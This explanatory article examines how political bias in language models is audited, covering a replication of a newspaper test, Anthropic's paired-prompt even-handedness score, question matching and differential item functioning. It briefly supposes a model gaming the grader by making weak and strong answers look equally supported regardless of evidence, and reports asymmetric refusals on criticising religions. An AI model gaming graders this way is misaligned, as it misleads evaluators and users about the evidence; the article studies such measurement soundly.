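Another of the Post's questions was "Should the government decide what classes colleges teach or should academic freedom prevail?" Many conservatives want elected officials to have some say over what public universities teach, but few would describe themselves as opponents of academic freedom. The wording presents one side as favoring academic freedom, which almost everyone supports, and the other as favoring government control. An audit could therefore count a centrist answer as left-leaning because it praises academic freedom. Asking whether professors or elected officials should decide which courses public universities offer would describe the same dispute more evenly.

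A position can also be popular with a party but hard to defend on the evidence. The critic's example is tariffs. Ample evidence shows that tariffs often do harm, and most Republicans cited it before Trump. A model that reports this evidence will now score as left-wing. The Decoder likewise points out that some of the right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus. In his essay *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall says that the study chose contentious topics with no clear right answer, but this describes the death penalty better than tariffs.

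A majority of Americans have supported capital punishment for decades, so the right-coded answer on the death penalty is not a fringe position. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro still argued only against the death penalty. GPT-5.5 also backed higher taxes on the wealthy and a single-payer healthcare system. Questions that assign one side a fringe position can't explain these results, so the critic had to find out how common such answers were after removing those questions.

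### Repeating the test in steps

The critic reran the Post's questions on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, collecting 150 answers from each model in each condition, or five per question. With the Post's instructions, GPT-5.5's results were similar to the published ones and Claude's were slightly less one-sided.

The critic next removed only the 30-word limit, and then the whole system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question. Finally, the critic dropped every question on which fewer than 30% of Democrats favoured the left-coded answer or fewer than 30% of Republicans favoured the right-coded one. This left 95 of the 150 answers.

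| Condition | GPT-5.5, left-only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% | 36.7 points |
| Same instructions, repeated | similar | 38.0% | |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% | 45.3 points |
| No system prompt | 34.0% | 9.3% | 24.7 points |
| No system prompt, 30% rule | 15.8% | 0% | 15.8 points |

In the last row, GPT-5.5 gave arguments from both sides in 81.1% of its answers, and Claude did so in all of its answers. The Post had found both sides in 16.7% of GPT-5.5's answers. GPT-5.5 was more one-sided than Claude in every condition, so the order in which the Post ranked the two doesn't depend on its instructions or its fringe questions.

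The word limit mattered because a model with only 30 words has little room for a second argument. More surprisingly, when the critic tested the other instructions one by one, "Do not give the essay a title" seemed to matter most, although its lead over the reading-level instruction was within the margin of error. The critic suspected that the word "essay" was responsible, because essays often argue for one side. Versions of the sentence without the word seemed to make answers less one-sided, but these differences were also within the margin of error.

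The word limit made balance harder but not impossible. Gemini gave both sides in 28 of its 30 answers to the Post, so GPT-5.5's tendency to use its 30 words for one side comes partly from the model itself. An auditor could reasonably study how models behave when they must be brief, but it would be a mistake to assume that users who set no limit get equally one-sided answers.

### How much came from the questions

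The 95 answers in the final row are a subset of the 150 in the row above it, so subtraction gives the result for the questions that the critic dropped. GPT-5.5 gave 51 left-only answers out of 150 before the filter and 15 out of 95 after it. The other 36 must have come from the 55 answers that the rule removed:

$$\frac{51 - 15}{150 - 95} = \frac{36}{55} \approx 65\%$$

The published figures fit this reconstruction. At five answers per question, 95 answers correspond to 19 questions, which means the rule removed the other 11. The percentages for both models also match whole numbers of answers. By the same calculation, 14 of Claude's 55 answers on the removed questions, or 25%, were left-only.

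| Questions | GPT-5.5, left-only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-only |
|---|---|---|
| 19 that passed the 30% rule | 16% | 0% |
| 11 that failed it | 65% | 25% |
| All 30 | 34% | 9% |

GPT-5.5 was about four times as likely to give a left-only answer to a dropped question as to one that passed. If failing questions make up a share $f$ of the test, its overall share of left-only answers is

$$L = (1 - f)\times 16\% + f \times 65\%$$

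With 11 failing questions out of 30, this gives 34%. For the same model, an auditor who used no failing questions would report 16%, and one who used them for half of the test would report about 41%.

The dropped questions didn't force models to be one-sided, since only a quarter of Claude's answers to them gave left-leaning arguments alone. We can't tell from this which model handled them better. Arguing both sides would be welcome on many political questions, but arguing for wars of conquest may just create a false balance.

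The instructions affected GPT-5.5 more than the questions did. Its left-only share fell by 64 points, from 80.0% to 15.8%. Removing the word limit and then the rest of the system prompt accounted for 46 of these points, and the 30% rule accounted for the other 18.

The critic applied the rule last, and a different order could have divided the 64 points differently. But applying the rule first would have lowered the Post's figure by at most 12 points. GPT-5.5 gave left-only answers to 24 of the 30 questions, or 80%. Even if those 24 included all 11 questions that the rule removed, 13 of the remaining 19 answers would still be left-only, or 68%. The fringe questions exaggerated GPT-5.5's one-sidedness, but they can't explain most of the Post's result.

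How much each change contributed is much less certain for Claude. Removing the instructions lowered its left-only share from 38.0% to 9.3%, and the rule removed the rest. But 38.0% of 150 answers is 57, and up to 55 of those could have been to the dropped questions, in which case the rule alone would have lowered the share to 2%. The results for the 19 remaining questions under the Post's instructions would settle this, and anyone can look for them in the raw data the critic has published.

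### Can the replication be trusted?

The critic chose the 30% rule after deciding that the Post's test was unfair. A threshold of 10% would have kept a question about expansion by force, which 11% of Republicans supported, and a threshold of 50% would have removed the question about expansion in general, which 49% supported. The critic could show how much the result depends on the threshold by repeating the calculation with values from 10% to 50%.

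The rule also allows large mismatches. For example, a question can pass with 95% of Democrats supporting the left-coded answer and 31% of Republicans supporting the right-coded one, a difference of 64 points. To make both answers about equally popular, an auditor would have to limit the difference between the two shares as well as set a minimum for each. The auditor would still have to match the questions on other properties.

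Support for a position can also change quickly. Republican support for buying Greenland rose from 44% in August 2025 to 52% five months later. A question that would have failed the rule a few years earlier can pass it after a party adopts a new position, so auditors who reuse old questions need recent polls.

Only 19 questions passed, so the 15.8% is imprecise. If GPT-5.5 answers each question the same way every time, the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 38%. The evidence for a difference between the questions that passed and those that failed is stronger. GPT-5.5 gave left-only answers on about 3 of the 19 questions that passed and 7 of the 11 that failed, and a difference that large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time.

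Language models labelled the answers in the replication. One judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, comes from the same company as GPT-5.5, but it matched 178 of the Post's 180 labels, which covered six models and 30 questions. It also agreed with all 95 labels it checked from the other judge, Claude Fable 5, in the filtered set. Claude Fable 5 agreed with 91.3% of GPT-5.6 Sol's labels for the answers without a system prompt, which include the filtered set. The two disagreed most about answers without the word limit, where Claude Fable 5 sometimes accepted answers as two-sided that barely considered the right-leaning view. The reviewing model also labelled 30 answers without seeing the judge's labels, and all 30 matched. The labels for the filtered questions are therefore fairly reliable, but the figures without the word limit depend more on how strict the judge is.

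### Mentioning both sides but favouring one

A chatbot that mentioned arguments from both sides in every answer but always recommended the left-wing policy would count as perfectly balanced under the Post's labels. The Post's test can therefore understate a lean as well as exaggerate it, and removing fringe questions does not correct the understatement.

The critic accepted the point and had the models rescore the answers using stricter criteria. Each resulting percentage corresponds to a whole number of the 95 answers in the filtered set.

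| Result for the filtered questions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Only left-leaning arguments | 15.8% | 0% |
| No serious presentation of right-leaning arguments | 21.1% | 0% |
| Some preference for the left | 72.6% | 29.5% |
| Left of centre overall | 67.4% | 15.8% |
| Solidly left overall | 10.5% | 0% |

The judges based their overall ratings on the amount and quality of the evidence for each side, the framing, the concessions and any final recommendation. They rated 64 of GPT-5.5's 95 answers left of centre, most of them only moderately so. The simpler labels had counted all but 18 of the 95 answers as two-sided, so at least 46 of the 77 two-sided answers were rated left of centre.

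In the same set of answers, GPT-5.5 left out the right's arguments 15.8% of the time and favoured the left 67.4% of the time. A user who wants to hear both sides might be satisfied with most of these answers, but a user who asks which policy is better would usually get a left-leaning reply.

The higher figure is less reliable. Two judges can easily agree on whether an answer contains an argument for school vouchers, but less easily on whether the whole answer is slightly left of centre. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found that models' ratings of slant often differ from the public's. Hall therefore argues that AI companies shouldn't rely on their own models to measure bias, and the same concern applies to a critic who uses those models. The critic had the judges score each other's work and checked a random subset by hand, but didn't ask a politically balanced group of people to rate the answers.

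Claude did much better on the stricter measure. The judges found no partisan preference in 81.1% of its answers. Another 15 answers were centre-left, so at most three could have been right of centre. Claude's remaining lean was small but still to the left, on questions where at least 30% of each party supported the answer assigned to that party.

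## Matching left and right questions for difficulty

A question can pass the 30% rule and still be harder for one side, because popularity is only one of the properties that affect how hard a question is to answer well. Many auditors write a prompt asking the model to argue for a policy, then reverse it to ask for the case against. The two prompts share a topic and a grammatical form but can still differ in difficulty.

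Paired left and right questions can differ in how much evidence supports each side. A model can cite many measurements to argue that human activity is warming the climate, but it has little honest material for arguing the opposite. Questions can also differ in how far experts agree, even on well-studied topics. Economists, for example, still disagree about the minimum wage's effect on jobs despite a great many studies. Popularity and tone can differ too. A call to abolish Social Security is much less popular than a call to keep it, and a prompt that calls abortion murder is more heated than one that calls it a medical decision. Some requests are also closer to content that developers train models to refuse. A request for arguments against immigration is closer to hateful generalisations than a request for arguments in favour of it.

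*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) paired prompts by literal reversal. For example, a model had to write one news article "supporting environmental policies" and another "opposing environmental policies". The study tested 11 models in 16 languages on 14 topics, and a grader model compared the answers in 12,318 pairs. It judged the model equally helpful to both sides in 85.5% of pairs overall, but in only 60 to 75% of those on gender, immigration and climate change. All 11 models did worse on these three topics. When the grader found an imbalance, it judged the supporting answer more helpful 11.5 times as often as the opposing one.

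The supporting side isn't always the left, because the topics include national identity and the military. On the three worst topics, though, most people would associate the supporting side with the left. The shared pattern could come from the prompts or from something common to the companies' training. Few conservatives oppose environmental policies in general, so the prompt against them doesn't represent conservatives well. But Gemini 3 Flash was even-handed in 99.6% of its pairs and Aya Expanse 32B in 69.2%, so the prompts did not force models to treat the two sides unequally.

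### How Anthropic turns two answers into a percentage

Anthropic's Paired Prompts test is the most widely reused audit of this type. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* explains that the company divided 60 broad categories, such as police reform, into 150 topics. It then combined each topic with nine types of task, such as listing the research behind a position or telling a funny story that supports it, to make 1,350 pairs of prompts.

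A grader model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, applies three criteria. For even-handedness, it reads both answers and chooses between three options: A is better, B is better, or (option C) they are similarly helpful. Language models assign a probability to each possible next word, and Anthropic uses the probability of "C". A pair counts as even-handed if this exceeds one half:

$$\text{even-handedness} = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } P(C) > 0.5}{\text{number of pairs}}$$

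If the grader gives A a probability of 45%, B 6% and C 49%, the pair fails. If C rises to 51%, the pair passes and counts as much as one where C is 99%. The final percentage therefore doesn't show how uneven the failed pairs were.

The grader rates each answer on its own for the other two criteria, refusals and opposing perspectives. Refusals need their own measure because a model that declined every request would treat both sides equally. In November 2025, Llama 4 refused most often, at 9%, while Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, at 46%.

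Anthropic treats the top four models, from Gemini 2.5 Pro at 97% to Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 94%, as about equally even-handed. Llama 4's 66% is less certain than it looks. When Anthropic regraded a sample with GPT-5, the new grades differed most from the original ones for Llama 4, because GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

Overall, the two graders agreed on 92% of pairs. Much of this agreement could be due to chance, because most pairs are even-handed. If each grader rates 90% of pairs as even-handed, they will agree on 82% (0.9² + 0.1²) by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance as a share of the maximum possible, was 0.55. Amayuelas and colleagues, who adapted Anthropic's grading instructions, found a larger difference between graders. On the same sample of pairs, Gemini 3 Flash judged 85.9%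 even-handed and GPT-5.4 mini 97.2%. This 11.3-point gap is larger than the gaps between most of the leading models in Anthropic's comparison.

### Later scores and Anthropic's caveats

Newer Claude models have scored higher. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) and *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 give the April and September results below. Phan and colleagues ran Anthropic's pairs on other companies' models. Anthropic announced the 99% scores in October, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article on the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot.

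| Model | Even-handedness | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95% | Anthropic, April 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | Anthropic, April 2026 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | Phan and colleagues, 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | Phan and colleagues, 2026 |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | Phan and colleagues, 2026 |
| Claude Mythos 5 (no system prompt) | 94.9% | Anthropic, September 2026 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (no system prompt) | 98.3% | Anthropic, September 2026 |
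| Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | 99% | Anthropic, October 2026 |

These figures don't give a reliable ranking of the models. Grok 4 scored 96% in Anthropic's test and Grok 4.3 scored 53% in the test by Phan and colleagues, but the tests differed in setup as well as model. The Stochastic Parrot found no pair count, grader or margin of error for the 99% scores. It ran its own 36 pairs on Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and a grader from outside Anthropic passed 34 to 36 of them. Even a score of 36 out of 36 is compatible with a true pass rate of about 90%.

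Anthropic notes that its test covers mainly American politics and only single answers to short prompts, that other graders might give different scores, and that results can vary between runs. It also says that adding requirements would lower every model's score, so the scores depend partly on how strict a definition it chose.

Every pair also has the same weight, although Anthropic says an ideal test might weight topics by their importance to the public. An auditor could base the weights on how people use AI models. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that, in an analysis of 250,000 conversations, 5.75% of the American ones touched on politics, policy or social issues. In these, people followed the news, researched policy and dealt with government services, among other things. A score weighted by such use would probably depend less on persuasive essays and funny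 stories.

### Where unequal evidence enters the score

The grader's criteria depend on the task. For arguments, Anthropic lists persuasiveness and evidence, including reputable statistics and expert testimony. For explanations, it lists comprehensiveness, clarity and accuracy. For creative work, it lists originality, execution and whether the piece holds the reader's attention.

A model with no political lean puts the same effort into both climate essays and uses the best evidence it can find for each. The essay that accepts human-caused warming will have more reputable statistics and expert testimony, so a grader that follows its instructions correctly may rate it higher. The probability of "C" then falls below one half and the pair fails. The model can avoid this by leaving evidence out of the strong essay or by making the weak one sound better supported than it is, but neither would make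 the model more honest.

To see how such pairs affect the total, we can use the additive model from the start. For pair $k$, the right answer's score minus the left answer's is

$$\text{gap}_k = b - (d_{R,k} - d_{L,k})$$

where $b$ is the lean and the bracket is the difference in difficulty. Suppose the grader passes a pair if the two answers are less than 10 points apart. In 80 of 100 pairs the two prompts are equally hard, in 10 the right-coded prompt is harder by 15 points, and in 10 the left-coded prompt is.

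| Model | Gap on equally hard pairs | Gap when right is harder | Gap when left is harder | Pairs that pass | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lean | 0 | −15 | +15 | 80% | 0 |
| Leans left by 8 points | −8 | −23 | +7 | 90% | −8 |

The model that leans left gets the higher even-handedness score. Its lean is too small to make it fail pairs whose prompts are equally hard, and it offsets the extra difficulty in pairs whose left-coded prompt is harder. Differences in difficulty can cancel out across pairs in an average gap, but every badly matched pair can lower an even-handedness score, whichever side it favours. Auditors can detect this by reporting how many failed pairs favoured each side. In this example, the neutral model would have 10 failures in each direction, and the leaning model would have 10 that all favoured the left.

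Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3%, failing only about 23 of the 1,350 pairs, so unequal evidence evidently doesn't keep all scores low. Either most pairs were matched well enough for this grader, or the model had learned to make both answers look equally strong regardless of the evidence. The score alone can't distinguish between these explanations, but independent fact-checks of both answers in each pair could.

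### A procedure for matching

Auditors can reduce these problems by measuring the difficulty of the questions before any model answers them.

1. Write more left-coded and right-coded items than the audit needs, because matching will eliminate some of them.
2. Pretest the items on people from both parties. Ask how many Democrats hold each left-coded position and how many Republicans hold each right-coded one. With 400 people from each party, the margin of error for each share is about ±5 points.
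3. Have raters score the other properties: strength of evidence, expert agreement, emotional charge and closeness to harmful content. They should see one item at a time, without its partner or any model's answers. Specialists can judge the evidence, while equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans should judge the charge. OpenAI reported no such check for its charged prompts.
4. Set a tolerance for each property, such as half a point on a five-point scale. Pair a left-coded item with a right-coded item on the same topic only if they are within the tolerance on every property.
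5. Check the balance of the whole set. A difference of 0.4 points may be acceptable in one pair, but if the left-coded item has the advantage in every pair, the differences will add up to a false lean.
6. Report the unmatched items too, with their scores and the property on which each one failed.

The auditor has to set the tolerances before seeing any results. Otherwise, they could easily try several and keep whichever gives the left-right gap they prefer.

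### An example with six items

The ratings and scores in this example are invented. An auditor has three left-coded and three right-coded items, none close to harmful content. Support is the share of the relevant party that holds the position, and the evidence rating also covers expert agreement.

| Item | Support | Evidence (1–5) | Charge (1–5) | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left: raise the minimum wage | 80% | 3.4 | 2.0 | 88 |
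| Right: don't raise the minimum wage | 74% | 3.2 | 2.2 | 84 |
| Left: ban assault weapons | 85% | 3.0 | 3.5 | 90 |
| Right: allow concealed carry in every state | 78% | 2.7 | 3.6 | 85 |
| Left: humans are the main cause of warming | 88% | 5.0 | 2.5 | 95 |
| Right: humans are not the main cause of warming | 60% | 1.0 | 3.0 | 53 |

The left-coded items average 91 and the right-coded ones 74, a gap of −17 points. The auditor allows the two items in a pair to differ by up to 10 points in support and 0.5 in evidence and charge. The pairs on wages and guns pass. The climate pair fails on support and evidence, although both of its positions would easily pass the 30% rule. Without the climate pair, the left-coded items average 89 and the right-coded ones 84.5, so the gap shrinks to −4.5 points.

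The balance check shows that the left-coded items still have slightly better evidence, by 0.2 points in one pair and 0.3 in the other. The auditor can estimate how much this matters by relating the gap in each pair to $E_k$, the evidence rating of the right-coded item minus that of the left-coded one:

$$\text{gap}_k = b + \beta E_k$$

A lean of $b = -2$ and an effect of $\beta = 10$ points per point of evidence fit all three pairs exactly. They give −2 − 2 = −4 for wages, −2 − 3 = −5 for guns and −2 − 40 = −42 for climate. By this estimate, the model would still lean left by 2 points if the evidence were equal. But the estimate depends heavily on the climate pair and on the assumption that each point of evidence has the same effect.

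Two matched pairs are also far too few. With gaps of −4 and −5, the 95% interval for the average gap runs from about −11 to +2, so the auditor can't rule out zero lean. If gaps typically vary by 15 points from pair to pair, the auditor needs about 96 matched pairs for a margin of error of ±3 points.

### What matching can get wrong

The most serious difficulty is that the property an auditor controls for may be part of the political dispute. Phan and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to criticise Christianity and then Islam. It wrote a long list of charges against Christianity, but declined to make what it called a blanket attack on Islam and offered to criticise particular doctrines or movements instead. If raters consider an attack on a minority religion closer to hate speech than an attack on Christianity, the auditor will discard this pair as badly matched. Phan and colleagues would count the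 difference in responses as clear bias, because they think the two requests deserve the same treatment.

Ratings of evidence can cause the same problem. If the specialists lean left and overrate the evidence for left-coded positions, their ratings will make a left-leaning model's answers look justified, and matching on those ratings will remove part of a real lean from the measured gap. Auditors can calculate the gap with and without matching on each disputed property, and repeat the matching with ratings from each party's supporters. If the gap depends on whose ratings they use, they should report both results.

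Another limit is regression to the mean, which makes items with unusual ratings look less unusual when new raters score them. Suppose that in the full pool the left-coded items average 4.0 for evidence and the right-coded items 2.5, with a reliability of 0.7, so 70% of the variation in ratings within each group is real. A left-coded and a right-coded item both receive a 3.3. For the left this is a low rating, probably too low, and for the right it is probably too high. The best estimate of each true value is

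$$\text{group average} + \text{reliability} \times (\text{rating} - \text{group average})$$

This gives 3.51 for the left-coded item and 3.06 for the right-coded one, so the "matched" items still differ by 0.45 points. At 10 score points per point of evidence, that difference alone would produce a false gap of −4.5, as large as the gap that remained in the example. Tripling the number of raters would raise the reliability to about 0.88 and cut the hidden difference to 0.19 points. An auditor can also have new raters score the chosen pairs to see how much of the apparent match was due to chance.

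Matching can also remove the topics that matter most. In the data from Amayuelas and colleagues, gender, immigration and climate change account for roughly half of the uneven pairs. If matching removed these three topics, the even-handed share would rise from 85.5% to about 90% without any change in the models. The new figure would be correct for the other 11 topics but a poor guide for someone asking a chatbot about immigration.

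Auditors can keep some of these topics by supplying the evidence themselves. Han (2026), in *Auditing Stance Asymmetry in Generative Explanations*, tested this approach on social groups instead of political sides. For example, models explained why a Black or a white employee was repeatedly interrupted in meetings. Other versions of the prompts replaced the group labels with descriptions of the two employees' roles, or stated evidence for or against an explanation. After these changes, the original difference looked less stable in 12 of 32 sets of prompts for one model and 11 of 32 for another, and it held up in the rest.

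*Polistemics* (2026) describes a similar pattern for German parties. In the standard condition, models scored between 94 and 99% for every party on an index of how faithful, well calibrated and impartial their answers were. When the models lacked the information they needed, Qwen's score for the left-wing party Die Linke was 28 points below its scores for the other parties. Such gaps came mainly from errors about what the sources supported, and differences in impartiality contributed little. Some apparent favouritism may therefore be a failure to handle poor information, although that would serve the affected party's voters no better.

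### If the facts favour one side

Some topics can't be matched because the evidence is one-sided. On climate change, for example, a model's accurate answers may make the right look worse, and it is unclear whether the resulting gap is bias.

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, studied an early version of this question with reward models, which score possible answers so that a language model can learn to produce high-scoring ones. They trained reward models of three sizes on four collections of true and false statements, such as science questions and everyday facts, then used them to score 13,855 pairs of left-wing and right-wing statements. The left-wing statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and collection, and the difference usually grew with model size.

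The cause was not obvious, because Fulay and colleagues had removed political material from the collections before training. That material made up less than 1% of three collections and about 2% of the fourth. They also trained a much simpler model that uses only short runs of words, to test whether false statements and right-wing statements shared a style. A shared style could explain the result only for the collection of everyday facts written by language models.

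The results by topic do not fit well with the idea that the reward models preferred the left because it was factually correct. Fulay and colleagues report a general difference in reward between left and right, and how far each topic deviates from it. Adding the two gives these differences in reward, where a negative figure means the models preferred the left.

| Topic | Difference in reward |
|---|---|
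| Labour unions | −0.23 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.12 |
| Renewable energy | −0.11 |
| Immigration | −0.10 |
| Climate change | −0.07 |
| Healthcare | +0.02 |
| Taxation | +0.03 |
| Death penalty | +0.15 |

The preference for the left was more than three times as large on labour unions as on climate change. If accuracy were the reason, climate change should be near the top of the table, since the value of unions depends much more on what people want from an economy. The right came out ahead on the death penalty, which is also largely a moral question.

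The statements may explain part of the left-leaning score gap. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote both the left and right statements and was told to keep each pair similar in style and length. Fulay and colleagues checked the statements for relevance and quality, but did not match them for how well evidence supported them or how extreme they were. If GPT-3.5 wrote more plausible statements for the left, a model trained to recognise truth would prefer them even if it had no political lean. The reward models were also small by current standards, so the study shows that truthfulness training can produce a left-leaning score gap, but not that it always will.

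Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, makes the stronger claim that a well-trained model has to lean left. Developers train models to be harmless and honest. The left puts more emphasis on avoiding harm and treating people fairly, and honest answers follow an expert consensus that the far right is more likely to reject. Hagendorff argues that calling this lean a bias therefore amounts to arguing against safety and honesty.

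One reply is that results vary too much between models for the lean to be inevitable. OpenAI and Google both train their models to be honest and to avoid harm, yet GPT-5.5 was far more one-sided than Gemini 3.1 Pro in The Washington Post's test. Hagendorff also acknowledges that developers' guidelines leave out values such as loyalty, authority and sanctity, which conservatives consider more important than liberals do. That choice of values helps explain where a lean might come from, but it doesn't remove the lean.

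The argument from honesty is stronger, but it covers only factual claims. Whether people are warming the climate is a factual question, but how much a country should pay to slow the warming also depends on how its citizens value jobs, future generations and other countries. A model can give everyone the same accurate account of the science and still favour one side's view of how much to spend.

Stray (2025) points out in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* that accuracy isn't enough for neutrality either, because a model can deceive people using only true facts, for example by choosing which ones to mention. Stray proposes that as many people as possible on each side should agree that an answer fairly includes their perspective, with the same percentage approving on both sides. People can accept that an answer describes their view fairly even if it also says the evidence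 is against them. But if one side rejects any answer that reports the evidence, a developer can equalise approval only by making the answer vaguer or by annoying the other side as well.

Phan and colleagues look for bias in inconsistent treatment rather than in opinions. By this standard, a model can firmly reject a false claim if it would apply the same scrutiny to an equally weak claim from the other side. The standard can be tested, because an unbiased model's gap should favour the right on topics where the evidence does, and should disappear where the evidence is equal. In the equation from the six-item example, $\beta$ is the effect of the evidence and $b$ is the lean that the evidence can't explain.

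Comparing types of task can also help show whether a gap comes from unequal evidence or from the model's lean. If someone asks what research supports a position, an accurate answer will be thinner for the side with less research, and that isn't bias. A funny story needs no research, so a model with no lean should write equally good ones for both sides. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 improved on Mythos 5 by treating the two sides more equally in humorous stories and in requests to persuade the user. The two models' scores differ by about 46 of the 1,350 pairs. Unequal evidence could explain some of Mythos 5's failures on persuasion, but it is a poor explanation for its failures on humour.

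## Testing whether a single question treats two groups differently

Auditors match left and right questions for difficulty by having raters judge them before anyone answers them. Psychometricians can also find unfair questions afterwards, by analyzing the answers. They developed their methods on human test takers, mostly school pupils and job applicants. The methods check each question for differential item functioning (DIF), which means that people who are equal on the trait the test measures answer the question differently depending on their group.

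### Impact and DIF

Analysts usually call the group they suspect of having an advantage the reference group ($R$), and the other the focal group ($F$). If $\theta$ is the trait that the test measures, an item is free of DIF when

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \theta, R) = P(\text{correct} \mid \theta, F) \quad \text{for every value of } \theta$$

The groups may still get different results on such an item, because one group may have more of the trait. This difference is called impact. Suppose two schools take the same fractions test. At the first school 80% of pupils have learned fractions, and at the second only 40% have. On one question, 90% of the pupils who know fractions and 30% of those who don't answer correctly, whichever school they attend. As a result, 78% of pupils at the first school and 54% at the second get the question right. The question has no DIF, and the 24-point gap reflects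 what the pupils know.

Now suppose that 60% of pupils at each school know fractions, but the question is about baseball averages and only the first school's pupils follow baseball. At the first school, 90% of the pupils who know fractions still answer correctly, as do 30% of those who don't. At the second school, the figures are 75% and 15%. Overall, 66% of pupils at the first school and 51% at the second answer correctly. Since the same share of pupils know fractions at both schools, there is no impact, and the whole 15-point gap is DIF.

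We could not have told which gap was fair from the overall percentages alone. Dorans and Holland (1992), in *DIF Detection and Description*, stress that analysts have to "compare the comparable", meaning pupils with the same level of the trait.

### Difficulty and discrimination

The two-parameter logistic model describes how the chance of a correct answer rises with the trait:

$$P_i(\theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_i(\theta - d_i)}}$$

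The item's difficulty, $d_i$ (textbooks usually write $b_i$), is again the trait level at which a person has an even chance of answering correctly. Discrimination, $a_i$, is how sharply the item separates people just below that level from people just above it. With a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1, a person at $\theta = -1$ has a 27% chance of answering correctly and a person at $\theta = 1$ has a 73% chance. With a discrimination of 2 instead, the chances are 12% and 88%.

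On an attitude questionnaire, an item with low discrimination is one that people with strong and weak convictions accept almost equally often.

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. In this model, the logarithm of the odds is $a_i(\theta - d_i)$. When every item has a discrimination of 1, this equals the trait minus the difficulty, as in the additive model of a bias audit.

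### Shifted and crossing curves

If an item has differential item functioning (DIF), each group has its own curve. Uniform DIF shifts the whole curve, so the item is harder for one group at every level of the trait. Non-uniform DIF changes the steepness, so the gap between the curves varies across trait levels and the curves may cross.

In the table below, the item has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1 for the reference group. With uniform DIF, its difficulty for the focal group is 0.5. With non-uniform DIF, its difficulty is 0 for both groups, but its discrimination for the focal group is 0.5.

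| Trait | Reference group | Focal group, uniform DIF | Focal group, non-uniform DIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 8% | 27% |
| −1 | 27% | 18% | 38% |
| 0 | 50% | 38% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 62% | 62% |
| 2 | 88% | 82% | 73% |

A bad translation could produce the pattern in the last column. If the question is vague in the focal group's language, able pupils gain less from their ability, and weak pupils guess about as well as anyone. The question then favours the focal group at the bottom of the scale and the reference group at the top. A method that measures only the average difference could miss this entirely.

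### The Mantel-Haenszel method, worked by hand

Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel published their method in 1959 for research on the causes of disease. *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure* (Holland and Thayer, 1986) discussed how to use it on test items. Analysts sort test takers by total score, which stands in for the trait being measured, and compare the two groups' answers to the item within each score level.

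At score level $k$, let $A_k$ and $B_k$ be the numbers of reference-group members who answer the item correctly and incorrectly, and $C_k$ and $D_k$ the same numbers for the focal group. $N_k$ is the total. The common odds ratio is

$$\alpha = \frac{\sum_k A_k D_k / N_k}{\sum_k B_k C_k / N_k}$$

An $\alpha$ of 1 means that people with equal scores have equal odds of a correct answer. If $\alpha$ is 2, the reference group's odds are twice as high.

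Here are invented results for 600 pupils, 300 from each group, on one item.

| Total score | Reference: correct | Reference: incorrect | Focal: correct | Focal: incorrect | $A_kD_k/N_k$ | $B_kC_k/N_k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 32 | 48 | 30 | 90 | 14.40 | 7.20 |
| Middle | 70 | 30 | 50 | 50 | 17.50 | 7.50 |
| High | 108 | 12 | 64 | 16 | 8.64 | 3.84 |
| All | 210 | 90 | 144 | 156 | 40.54 | 18.54 |

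In the first row, 32 × 90 / 200 is 14.40 and 48 × 30 / 200 is 7.20. The common odds ratio is 40.54 / 18.54, or 2.19.

Educational Testing Service (ETS), which develops the SAT and many licensing exams, converts this ratio to its own scale of item difficulty, the delta scale, on which one unit of log-odds equals 2.35 points:

$$\text{MH D-DIF} = -2.35 \ln(\alpha)$$

The minus sign makes the result negative when an item favours the reference group. In the example, ln(2.19) is 0.78, so the result is −1.84. ETS then sorts items into three categories.

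| Category | Size of the result, ignoring its sign | Statistical condition |
|---|---|---|
| A, negligible | Below 1, or | not significantly different from 0 |
| B, intermediate | At least 1 | significantly different from 0, but does not meet both conditions for C |
| C, large | At least 1.5 | significantly greater than 1 |

If half of the reference group answers an item correctly, a result of −1 means about 40% of focal-group members with the same scores do, and −1.5 means about 35% do.

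The item in the example is large enough for category C, but the sample may be too small. To find out, we need the standard error of the log odds ratio, which is the square root of

$$\text{Var}(\ln \alpha) = \frac{\sum_k (A_kD_k + \alpha B_kC_k)\,[A_k + D_k + \alpha(B_k + C_k)]/N_k^2}{2\left(\sum_k A_kD_k/N_k\right)^2}$$

This gives a standard error of 0.19, or 0.45 on the delta scale. By the rule of thumb in *Mantel-Haenszel DIF and PROX are Equivalent!*, the result must exceed 1 by about two standard errors for an item to be in category C. Here that means at least 1.89, so this item falls just short and goes into category B. With five times as many pupils and the same percentages, the standard error on the delta scale would be 0.20 and the item would be in category C.

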